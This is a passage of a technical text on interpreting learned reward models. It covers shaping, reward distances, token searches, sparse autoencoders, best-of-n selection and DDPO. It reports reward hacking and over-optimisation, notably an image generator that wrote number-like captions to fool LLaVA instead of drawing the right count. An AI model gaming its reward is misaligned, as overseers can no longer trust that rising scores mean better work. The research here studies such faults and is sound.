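$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over three steps, the additions to the discounted total are

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \gamma^2\left[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\right] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

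The discounted potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. After *T* steps, only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's actions can't change the starting state, and the other term approaches zero if play continues indefinitely. If episodes end, the potential of every final state must be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes.

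*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that no other change except multiplying all rewards by a positive number is guaranteed to do so unless one knows more about the environment.

Designers use shaping to speed up learning, but a bonus of the wrong form can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a simulated bicycle that earned reward for riding towards a goal but lost none for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. A bonus based on a potential function would have taken that reward back when the bicycle rode away.

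### A chain of three states

Suppose an agent starts in A, can move on to B, and from there to G, where the episode ends. Only the move from B to G pays 1, and γ is 0.9. Now set Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(A) = Φ(G) = 0. The table also includes two ways of wasting time in B:

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| B to G | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |
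| Waiting in B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

The path from A to G is worth 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 under the shaped reward and 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original. Going to B and waiting there forever is worth 0 under both, and so is moving back and forth between A and B. The best behaviour is still to go straight to G, although the transition from A to B now has the highest reward.

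Shaping also lowers the value of each state by exactly its potential, as Klassen shows, so B has a value of −9 instead of 1. A picture that maximises a value function can therefore change as much as one that maximises a reward. The gap between the values of two actions in the same state stays the same, because both fall by the same amount, so the target that widens this gap is the least affected by shaping among those that Rupprecht and colleagues used for Atari agents.

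The condition on final states matters for reward models trained on preferences, because their zero point is arbitrary. If we add 1 to every reward in the original chain, moving from B to G is worth 2, but waiting in B forever is worth 10, so the agent would never finish.

### What a single high-scoring transition can show

For the shaped chain, a search for high predicted reward finds the move from A to B. A search for low predicted reward only along the direct path finds the move to G, the only move the designer wanted to reward. Someone who saw both results might conclude that the agent will avoid G. That conclusion would be wrong, even though the search worked correctly and the pictures were accurate.

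A potential can also hide the goal completely. If Φ is set to the value of each state, so that Φ(A) = 0.9 and Φ(B) = 1, both moves along the best path get a reward of 0, including the one that reaches the goal, and every mistake gets a negative reward.

How much this matters depends on the training data. Filan's CoinRun networks learned from the true reward of each transition, which rules out shaping on ordinary transitions. Preferences constrain only the total reward of each clip. If all clips ran between the same two states and γ were 1, shaping would change every total equally, so comparing clips could not reveal it. The short clips that Christiano and colleagues used start and end in many different states, so they do constrain the potential function. But people often prefer clips that show progress, and a model trained on their choices may learn to reward progress too.

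Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that this kind of equivalence also requires a reward that depends on the whole transition. A model that sees only the next observation can add a bonus for entering a state but can't subtract one for leaving it. If it scores a reachable state highly, the agent has an incentive to stay there. The same problem arose when Rahtz and colleagues' contractors gave high ratings for being near an apple. Under a positive potential, waiting beside the apple would have slightly reduced the agent's reward on every step.

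### Optimising whole trajectories

Searching over trajectories avoids much of this problem, since the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. It works fully only under three conditions.

The starting state has to be fixed. A search that can choose where to start picks B in the original chain, where B has a value of 1 and A has a value of 0.9, but it picks A in the shaped chain, where B has a value of −9.

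The trajectory also has to reach the end of the episode or be very long. A one-step clip from A ends in B and scores 9. Lengthening the clip helps only slowly if γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, the score of a 50-step clip still includes 61% of the potential of its last state.

Finally, the search has to discount rewards as the agent does. Without discounting, the shaped rewards on the path from A to G add up to 9 − 9 = 0, so reaching the goal would score no higher than standing still in A, which also totals 0.

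Few searches meet all three conditions. ReQueST chooses its own starting states and uses short clips, but people label each of its transitions, which limits how much of a potential its reward model can add. The same search on a model trained from preferences would lack this protection. One remedy is to compare trajectories of equal length with the same first and last states. The potential then adds the same amount to each, so any difference in discounted total reward comes from the behaviour in between.

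### Simplifying the reward before displaying it

Jenner and Gleave remove the shaping instead. Among all reward functions equivalent to the learned reward *r*, their method looks for the one that is easiest to read:

$$r' = \arg\min_{\hat{r} \sim r} J(\hat{r})$$

The symbol ∼ means "equal up to potential shaping", and the cost *J* is lower for simpler rewards. A second network, or a table in a gridworld, represents the potential, and gradient descent adjusts it to lower the cost. The reward model stays fixed, and the method needs only its outputs, so it works for any kind of reward model.

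No formula captures everything that makes a reward readable, so Jenner and Gleave suggest showing people the results for several costs. They tested two:

$$J_{\text{sparse}} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(r_t)\right], \qquad J_{\text{smooth}} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(r_t - r_{t+1})\right]$$

where *f*(*x*) is either |*x*| or log(1 + |*x*|). The sparse cost favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, so a reader has only a few transitions to look at. The smooth cost favours rewards that change little from one step to the next, so a reader can follow the trend.

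Jenner and Gleave first tested preprocessing on 10-by-10 gridworlds, which are small enough to display the reward for every possible move. In one test, the original reward was 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere. They disguised it with potentials based on the distance to the goal, and with a random potential that made the picture unreadable. Preprocessing recovered something close to the original each time. It also worked for a reward that favoured a diagonal path to the goal, even though that reward is not sparse.

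Learned rewards were harder to simplify. A gridworld model trained on simulated preferences still looked very noisy after preprocessing, although the goal tended to stand out somewhat more. A model learned from expert demonstrations differed even more from the true reward. In the mountain car task, a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. When the rewards from two preference-trained models were plotted over time during expert drives, preprocessing made the curves clearly simpler, especially for the model whose simulated labels came from a shaped reward, but some noise remained.

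Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned models, because the method had recovered clean curves from shaped versions of the true mountain car reward. Preprocessing can therefore help separate harmless differences from harmful ones. However, Jenner and Gleave judged readability from the plots and did not test whether people found faults more easily.

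They also warn that equivalent rewards can differ in how hard they are to learn from, so an agent trained on the original model may never find the behaviour that is obvious from the simplified picture.

### Difficulties with image inputs

None of these experiments used images. For a CoinRun reward model, the potential would be another image network, trained on ordinary observations and unreliable on other images. A search for images with a high simplified reward could then exploit errors in the potential instead of errors in the reward model. If the potential network gave some noise image a value of 1,000, the search would find that image even if the reward model's prediction for it was 0. Running the search on the original reward model as well, and reporting both scores for each image, would reveal such cases.

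The sparsest equivalent reward also depends on which transitions are used to compute the cost. If the data for the three-state chain contain only the moves from A to B and from B to G, that reward is zero on both, because the potential can absorb all the reward, and the picture would show no goal. The 10-by-10 gridworlds included every possible move, so hiding the goal would have meant small penalties on many wrong moves. Recordings of a skilled player contain few wrong moves. In mountain car, the cost used the same kind of transitions as the plots, which showed expert drives, so a flat curve there is ambiguous. Adding recordings of poor play would help.

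For saliency maps, Jenner and Gleave suggest a cost function that makes the gradients sparse instead of the rewards. The map would then highlight fewer pixels if there is a potential that removes the others.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Another way to remove shaping is to convert each reward into a standard form. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, use

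$$C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') - m(s) + \gamma\left(m(s') - \bar{m}\right)$$

where *m*(*s*) is the average reward for going from *s* to a random next state with a random action, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of *m* over random states. In the three-state chain, with each state equally likely, the standard form gives 0.2 for A to B and 0.57 for B to G. It gives these numbers for both the original and the shaped reward, so the move to the goal scores higher again. A search could use this standard form as its target.

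Their distance, EPIC, then measures how strongly two standardised rewards correlate over a set of transitions. For a correlation ρ, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.7 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Correlating the total rewards of episodes is simpler, but the result depends on the starting states for the reason given above. In a task where an agent moves along a line, the distance based on total rewards was 0.56 for two equivalent rewards, while EPIC's was below 0.001.

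Gleave and colleagues also compared learned rewards with the true one in a small maze, then trained agents on each. The table gives the distances for transitions from random play and from a mixture of random and expert play. A return closer to zero is better:

| Reward | Distance, random play | Distance, mixed play | Agent's true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
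| Preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Researchers can use such distances to group learned rewards by similarity even when they have no true reward to compare them with. Gleave and colleagues suggest that someone could then inspect one model closely and draw some conclusions about the rest of its group.

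The standard form is less reliable for learned rewards because its averages include transitions that can't occur, such as a jump from A straight to G, and the learned reward for such a transition is likely to be arbitrary. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to stay close to possible transitions, and it predicted agents' performance better in two simulated tasks. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) finds that both distances still work less well when the data cover few transitions, and proposes a version that tolerates these gaps.

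*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also treats reward functions as equivalent when they differ only in how they spread the same average reward over an action's possible outcomes. If an action always has an equal chance of leading to X or Y, a reward of 1 for either outcome is equivalent to 100 for X and −98 for Y, because both average 1. A search for high-reward outcomes would pick out X under the second function, although the agent can't choose X over Y. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one of the paper's measures of distance between reward functions had a correlation of 0.86 with the true reward lost by following the wrong function, compared with 0.78 for EPIC and DARD.

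*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports almost no correlation between a reward's EPIC distance to a reference reward and its benchmark score in robot tasks (−0.08 in one set of tasks and +0.08 in another). The distances were computed only on transitions from competent policies, whereas Gleave and colleagues recommend broader coverage. A reward can also be far from the reference and still produce good behaviour in a particular task, so a large distance does not prove that the reward is faulty.

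The "Mirage" reward in the table shows the opposite failure. Gleave and colleagues designed it to match the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random play rarely reaches that spot, so the measured distance from the true reward was only 0.02, yet agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as the worst in the table. A search for states with high predicted reward would find the spot, provided its generative prior allowed the agent to be there.

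## Reward models for language and image generators

A chatbot's reward model gives one score to a whole answer, so there are no intermediate states whose potentials could obscure what it rewards. However, the people who provide preference data compare answers to the same prompt, so the scores can include an arbitrary constant that differs from prompt to prompt. A search should therefore keep the prompt fixed and vary only the answer. Otherwise it may find a prompt with a high constant instead of a good answer.

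Text is also harder to search than pictures. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer replaces each token with a list of numbers, and the model is differentiable with respect to those numbers. But a small step along the gradient leads to numbers that match no token, and a step large enough to reach another token may go beyond the range where the gradient is accurate. A program can use the gradient to choose which replacements to try, but it has to run the reward model on each one to find out whether the score rises.

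### Trying every one-token answer

If an answer is only one token long, a program can score every possible answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), using ten reward models from RewardBench, a public benchmark and leaderboard. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Six were based on Meta's Llama 3 language models and four on Google's Gemma 2. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer, which meant about 128,000 tokens for Llama and 256,000 for Gemma.

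This search doesn't depend on a starting point, step size or generative prior, so it is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer. It quickly becomes impractical for longer answers, because the Llama vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers and two quadrillion three-token answers.

The extremes differed greatly even between two models from the same developer:

| Reward model | Among the highest-scoring tokens | Among the lowest-scoring tokens |
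|---|---|---|
| Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder", "HOPE" | words for violence, slurs, swear words |
| Llama-based, 3 billion parameters | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "opportunity" | mostly fragments of program code |

Christian and colleagues suggest that the Gemma-based model's lowest scores come from training it to penalise harmful answers, while the Llama-based model's lowest scores come from training it to penalise unhelpful ones. The Gemma-based model also gave one of its lowest scores to "pathologist", perhaps because the word is associated with death.

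Both models placed some words for minority groups near the bottom. Odd answers to this prompt should get low scores, but these words scored lower than thousands of equally odd ones. Christian and colleagues suspect that the words appear mostly in the rejected answers of the training data, and that the models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves.

### Comparing the models with people and with each other

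The ten models score tokens on very different scales, with averages ranging from −30.4 to 16.6, so Christian and colleagues compared rankings instead of scores. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

The human ranking came from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things and choose the one they rank higher. About 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million comparisons of more than 7,000 items. The average τ between a reward model's ranking and the human ranking was 0.29. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings ordered about 64% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% for random rankings. The reward models' rankings were closer to each other, with an average τ of 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. The top item was "Unconditional love" for five of the ten models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book *Gödel,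 Escher, Bach* for another.

Some disagreement with the visitors is unsurprising, because they are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they answered a slightly different question. But a few differences are too large to dismiss on these grounds. The visitors ranked "Black people" at about 203, while the models' average rank for it was 6,591. For "Human sexual activity", the ranks were 45 and 5,913. The models may have learned to avoid these subjects altogether, although the subjects are harmless in many contexts.

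Because the models disagree, visualising one reward model also reveals little about others with similar benchmark scores. All ten models scored well on the same benchmark, yet the answer that one rated highest could get an unremarkable score from another.

Christian and colleagues also used prompts asking for the best and the worst thing ever. Many tokens scored low for both prompts, and a few evasive answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored high for both. A reward model therefore does not simply rank words from good to bad, because changing "best" to "worst" would then reverse the ranking. A high score for "depends" shows that the model rewards the word as an acceptable reply, not for what it stands for.

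Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, partly because positive words are more common in English. After Christian and colleagues accounted for each word's emotional tone, the effect remained clear in only two of the ten models for "best", but in eight for "worst".

### Longer answers

For answers of several tokens, Christian and colleagues used the gradient to choose candidate token replacements, then checked their actual scores. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model, the average score for a single token was −5.3. The word "LOVE" alone scored 4.6, and adding the asterisks that mark bold type in Markdown, a simple formatting language, raised the score to 9.0.

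The highest-scoring longer answers were ungrammatical mixtures of praise, emoji, friendly closing words and remarks that the question is subjective. A chatbot would almost never write them. They are the text equivalent of Filan's high-scoring noise, but they are easier to learn from because a reader can recognise the elements and test them separately, for example by adding a friendly closing line to ordinary answers and measuring how much their scores rise.

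This search may not find the best answer, and different starting texts led to different results with similar scores. It also ignores how likely a chatbot is to produce the text, so it shows what the reward model would score highly rather than what training will produce.

### Preferences inherited from the language model

To build a reward model for text, developers take a trained language model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single score, and continue training it on human comparisons. A word's high score may therefore come from the original language model rather than from the comparisons.

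Comparing the ten models from the leaderboard could not settle this, because the models built from Llama and Gemma also differed in size, developer and training data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, therefore trained their own models. They used two word lists compiled by psychologists, one about individual achievement ("agency"), with words such as "success" and "skills", and the other about relationships ("communion"), with words such as "love" and "friends".

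They first extended the token search to 54 prompts, half of them requests for something good and half requests for something bad. On the requests for something good, the Llama-based models from the leaderboard ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did, with moderate differences of 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring tokens in an average Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, compared with about four communion words and two agency words in an average Llama-based model.

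They then trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same 77,000 comparisons with identical settings. The gap between the models was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. In further runs with another dataset, it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the gap substantially. For reward models built from Qwen, a third family of language models, even that many comparisons did not close the gap to the other two.

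This is strong evidence that the starting model matters, since nothing else differed between the runs. It also suggests a better control for visualisations of reward models built from language models. An earlier section proposed repeating the search on a network with random weights, but repeating it on a copy of the reward model from the start of preference training would be more informative. Text that already scores highly on that copy does so for reasons that have little to do with the preference comparisons.

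### Treating the difference between two language models as a reward

Christian and colleagues also traced the preferences back to the language models themselves. Their method relies on the fact that any language model can be described as a version of another one that has been tuned on some reward. If π₁ and π₂ are the two models' probabilities for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, then this reward is, apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt,

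$$r(x, y) = \ln \pi_2(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_1(y \mid x)$$

One can then search for the tokens with the highest and lowest reward, just as with an ordinary reward model. But the plain difference has a familiar problem. If π₁ gives a meaningless token a probability of 10⁻¹² and π₂ gives it 10⁻⁸, its reward is 9.2, although neither model will ever write it. A sensible word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 gets only 1.4. To correct this, Christian and colleagues multiplied the difference by the token's average probability in the two models:

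$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\pi_1 + \pi_2\right)\left(\ln \pi_2 - \ln \pi_1\right)$$

The sensible word now scores 0.35 and the meaningless token almost 0. The weighting has the same purpose as a generative prior.

They tested this score by training a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, then checking which of several scores best recovered those words. The weighted difference recovered them best. When they used it to compare the original models, "Freedom" was the token Llama favoured most over Gemma, and "Love" was the token Gemma favoured most over Llama, apart from a Markdown formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

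The planted preference was a fairly easy test because it affected single words, which are what a token search looks for. A preference for flattery or long answers would be much harder to detect this way.

### Naming the features inside a reward model

A sparse autoencoder describes a network layer's activity with a few active features at a time. Researchers can use it to divide the score of an existing input among these features, rather than to search for an input that gets a high score. They look at the texts that activate a feature, name it, and measure how much it raises or lowers the reward.

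In an informal experiment in 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. They found features that lowered the reward for web addresses and repeated text, and others that raised it for thanks and for conceding that the user was right. Editing answers confirmed the direction of these effects; for example, adding polite phrases to a correct answer raised its reward. But removing a feature from the network's activity usually accounted for only part of the difference in reward between two answers. The researchers also examined only the 2,000 out of about 155,000 comparisons with the largest differences in reward, so they could easily have missed features that matter in ordinary conversations.

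Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model from the start. Their design, called SARM, works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activity in a middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using only the last token of each sentence, where the network is more likely to represent the meaning of the whole sentence.
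2. Remove all the layers above this one and attach the autoencoder's encoder in their place.
3. Keep the encoder fixed, and train the remaining layers and one weight per feature on about 80,000 human comparisons.

If $z_i$ is the activation of feature *i* at the end of an answer and $w_i$ is its weight, the reward is

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The difference between the rewards of two answers is therefore a sum of separate contributions:

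$$r_A - r_B = \sum_i w_i \left(z_i^A - z_i^B\right)$$

In a network whose layers hold 4,096 numbers, SARM's settings give 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active for any answer. That many features is still a long list for a person to read, but most of them may cancel out between two similar answers.

### How far to trust the names

GPT-4o, a language model, named the features based on texts that activated them. Some names fit the examples well. For instance, a feature named for harmful actions and advice, which has a negative weight, responded to texts about stealing card details and deleting evidence. Others fit less well. One of the three published examples for the feature "Ethical considerations" is a standard closing line inviting further questions. This feature has a positive weight, so SARM could be rewarding ethical advice or polite endings. Adding the closing line to answers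 unrelated to ethics would help to determine which.

The training method is another reason for caution, because the encoder stays fixed while the layers below it keep changing. A feature may therefore come to mean something different from what it meant when the autoencoder was trained. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by naming the features only after training ends, but a feature may by then mix several meanings.

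One experiment tested whether changing the weight of a single safety-related feature could control the reward. The rewards for good answers to safety questions rose clearly, while those for other answers barely changed. This shows that the feature is active mainly on the intended answers, but does not otherwise confirm that its name is accurate. Part of the result also follows from the design, since changing a feature's weight cannot affect answers in which that feature is inactive.

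Using the features did not seem to make the reward model less accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model with 7.5 billion. When they replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. The trained features therefore help predict preferences, although they are not necessarily easy for people to understand.

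*SAFER* (2025) applies the autoencoder to an existing reward model and compares the features for chosen and rejected answers to find those related to safety. *SparseRM* (2025) applies it to a language model instead, and trains only a small single-layer network to turn the features into a reward.

All of these methods depend on the texts that researchers supply. A feature that only strange text activates will look inactive if they supply none, so nobody will name it. A search for high-scoring text can find such text but does not explain its score. A researcher could run the autoencoder on the highest-scoring texts from a search, name the features that contribute most, and test those names on ordinary answers. Picking the features with the largest weights would not replace the search, because there may be no text that activates them all at once.

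### Best-of-*n* selection as a weak search

The simplest way to restrict a text search to plausible answers is to sample *n* answers to the same prompt from a language model and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. The language model is the generative prior. The method needs no gradients, and every result is an answer the language model could have produced without the search.

How far this moves away from the prior can be calculated. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of an answer under the language model, and *F*(*x*) the share of its answers that score no higher than *x*. If no two answers have the same score and each single answer is rare, the probability that *x* is the best of *n* samples is approximately

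$$q(x) = n\, F(x)^{n-1}\, p(x)$$

because any of the *n* samples could be *x*, and the other *n* − 1 must all score lower. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior is the average of ln(*q*/*p*) over the selected answers:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln F(x)\right] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because ln *F* averages −1/*n* over the selected answers. For *n* = 16, the divergence is about 1.8 nats, the unit for information measured with natural logarithms. On average, the selected answer beats about 94% of the language model's answers.

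*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same expression as an upper bound. The true divergence can be much smaller if the language model has only a few likely answers. With ten equally likely answers, it cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats, but for *n* = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows examples in which the exact divergence levels off as *n* grows while the formula keeps rising.

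Since *F* is at most 1, no answer can become more than *n* times as likely as it was before. This makes best-of-16 a safe way to choose an answer, but a poor way to find rare faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that the reward model wrongly scores above every normal answer. The table shows how often the selected answer contains the phrase:

| Samples *n* | Divergence from the prior (nats) | Selected answers with the phrase |
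|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.8% |

When *n* is small, the reward model seems to work well, and the selected answers show its ordinary preferences. As *n* grows, the average predicted reward keeps rising, but eventually nearly every selected answer exploits the fault. Researchers use the term reward over-optimisation for this pattern, in which increasing the predicted reward beyond some point makes the results worse.

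Reinforcement learning can reach the same point without drawing 60,000 samples for every prompt. Each update makes high-scoring outputs a little more likely, and the next samples come from the updated model. An output that was extremely rare at first can become common after many updates.

### Tuning an image generator on a reward

Reward models for images usually score how attractive a picture is or how well it matches a prompt. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) has three baselines that search for pictures such a model scores highly. They all leave the generator unchanged. One generates 16 pictures for a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. Another tries different prompts. The third, DOODL, follows the reward's gradient back through the whole denoising process to adjust the starting noise.

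Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, changed the generator's weights instead. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), treats each of the 50 denoising steps as an action. In each step, the generator predicts the average of a normal distribution and draws the next, slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$ from it. The probability of that step is therefore easy to calculate. Only the finished picture $x_0$ gets a reward. For a prompt *c* and generator weights θ, the basic version of the method changes the weights in the direction

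$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

The program first subtracts the average reward for the same prompt from each picture's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes every step that led to an above-average picture more likely and every step that led to a below-average one less likely. The program collects 256 pictures, updates the weights and repeats.

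The formula uses the reward's value but not its gradient, so the method also works with rewards that aren't differentiable, such as the size of an image file. After tuning, the generator's ordinary output shows what earns a high reward. This is a form of feature visualisation that produces a whole generator instead of one picture.

Black and colleagues used it with three simple rewards, starting from Stable Diffusion:

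| Reward | What the tuned generator produced |
|---|---|
| Small file after JPEG compression | smooth animals without backgrounds |
| Large file after JPEG compression | sharp edges and fine noise |
| High score from an aesthetics model | artistic drawings instead of realistic pictures |

The aesthetics model was trained on 176,000 human ratings, and the top-rated images were mostly artworks. The drawings therefore reflected what the model actually rewarded. They would have shown a user who wanted beautiful photographs that this was the wrong reward.

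Further training to produce large files eventually destroyed the animals and left only noise. This noise differs from what Filan found in CoinRun, because the file size was measured correctly and no network had made a mistake. The designers had rewarded large files, and noise produces the largest ones. An optimised input can therefore look like nonsense even when the reward is exactly what someone specified.

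### Separating the reward from the generator's habits

Black and colleagues published series of pictures generated from the same prompt and random noise at different stages of training. Each series begins with an unoptimised sample, so viewers can see what has changed.

They still can't always tell why it changed. In another experiment, the reward measured how well each picture matched its prompt, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture, and a program measured how similar the description was to the prompt. The pictures matched the prompts better after training, but nearly all of them also started to look like cartoons or other artwork.

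Black and colleagues offer two explanations for the cartoon style. In the generator's training data, animals doing human activities may appear mostly in cartoons, so the style comes along with the subject. Or simple cartoons may be easier for LLaVA to describe, so the reward model gives the style itself a higher reward. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by comparing the rewards for photographs and cartoons of the same scenes.

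The amount of training matters too, because the generator starts as the prior and moves away from it with every update. Stopping early therefore has a similar effect to using a strong prior in the searches of earlier sections, where the prior stayed fixed and a number λ set its strength. For their main examples, Black and colleagues chose the last version before the pictures began to deteriorate. That makes sense for producing good pictures, but someone looking for faults in the reward would also want to see the later versions.

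### Written numbers instead of the right number of animals

The clearest case of reward hacking came from prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to write text in the picture that loosely resembled the requested number, but it did not learn to count. One picture had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

The reward came from LLaVA's description, as before, rather than from a program that counts animals. Black and colleagues conclude that LLaVA mistook the writing for the number of animals. Earlier research had shown that text inside a picture can mislead such models. The picture makes the fault easy to understand, whereas a graph of the rising reward would have made the generator seem to be getting better at counting.

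Two edits would be enough to confirm the explanation. Painting over the text should lower the reward, and adding similar text to an unaltered picture of eight turtles should raise it. People can also read the description that LLaVA produces as a step in this reward, whereas a reward model that outputs only a number has no such step to inspect. If LLaVA describes the picture as six turtles, the error is in the description rather than in the comparison with the prompt.

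Best-of-16 selection would probably have missed this fault, because it can make captioned pictures at most 16 times as common, and an image generator seldom adds an unrequested caption. DDPO could reinforce even poor imitations of writing and then build on them.

### Detecting and limiting over-optimisation

Scoring the pictures with a second reward model that was not used in training can reveal over-optimisation. Black and colleagues trained a generator on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and scored its pictures with the aesthetics model. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetics score fell within 25,000 reward evaluations. There was no comparable drop for the other three prompts, and the pictures still looked good after 20,000 evaluations.

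A fall in the second score suggests that the pictures may be worse, but does not prove it. The aesthetics model has a bias towards artwork and cannot count wolves, so it could also give a worse picture a higher score. If both reward models share a fault, neither score will reveal it. The most direct way to find out what happened is to look at the pictures from before and after the score fell.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original generator, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the ideal case, this gives the same exponential weighting of the prior as the sampling method described earlier. But Black and colleagues consider over-optimisation unsolved, and cite earlier work on language models suggesting that such penalties may in practice do no better than stopping training early. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024)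 proposes changes to the training method itself and tests them with three reward models for images.

The penalty also helps visualisation by preserving variety. Consider a generator that initially produces two kinds of picture equally often, with rewards of 10 and 9.9. If training only maximises the average reward, the second kind eventually disappears. With an exponential weighting and β = 1, the generator would still produce it about 48% of the time. Someone who saw only the result without the penalty would conclude that the reward model scores the first kind much higher, when the two scores are nearly equal.

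## Controlled tests of whether optimised images inform people

The captions above the turtles made one reward's fault easy to recognise. Most optimised pictures are harder to interpret, and people can be confident in a wrong interpretation. Several groups have therefore tested whether such pictures help people predict a network's responses or find its faults. Nearly all studied image classifiers, so their results apply only partly to reward models.

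### Predicting what a unit responds to

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people understood single filters in Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier. Participants saw reference pictures that activated a filter very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, they thought activated the filter strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

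The references were images optimised with Olah and colleagues' method in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others. The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without references, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay people. With a single strongly activating reference, accuracy was 65% for an optimised image and 73% for a photograph.

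The optimised images conveyed information, but photographs conveyed more. The comparison somewhat favours photographs because the reference photographs come from the same collection as the test pictures, so people can match them by general appearance.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested Olah and colleagues' claim that optimised images separate what activates a unit from what merely accompanies it. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part. One square lowered the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

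The study had 323 crowdworkers, with 50 in each of five main conditions. Those who saw no references were right 60% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw optimised images and 66% to 67% for those who saw photographs. Always choosing the copy whose main object is less covered would give the right answer 63% of the time, and this requires no knowledge of the unit. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. The squares had a fixed size and could not isolate small features, so the task may have been too coarse to detect a modest advantage for any kind of reference.

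People were no more accurate when they saw optimised images together with dataset examples, as defenders of feature visualisation often recommend, than when they saw either kind alone. The combined condition, one of five, showed five photographs and four optimised images.

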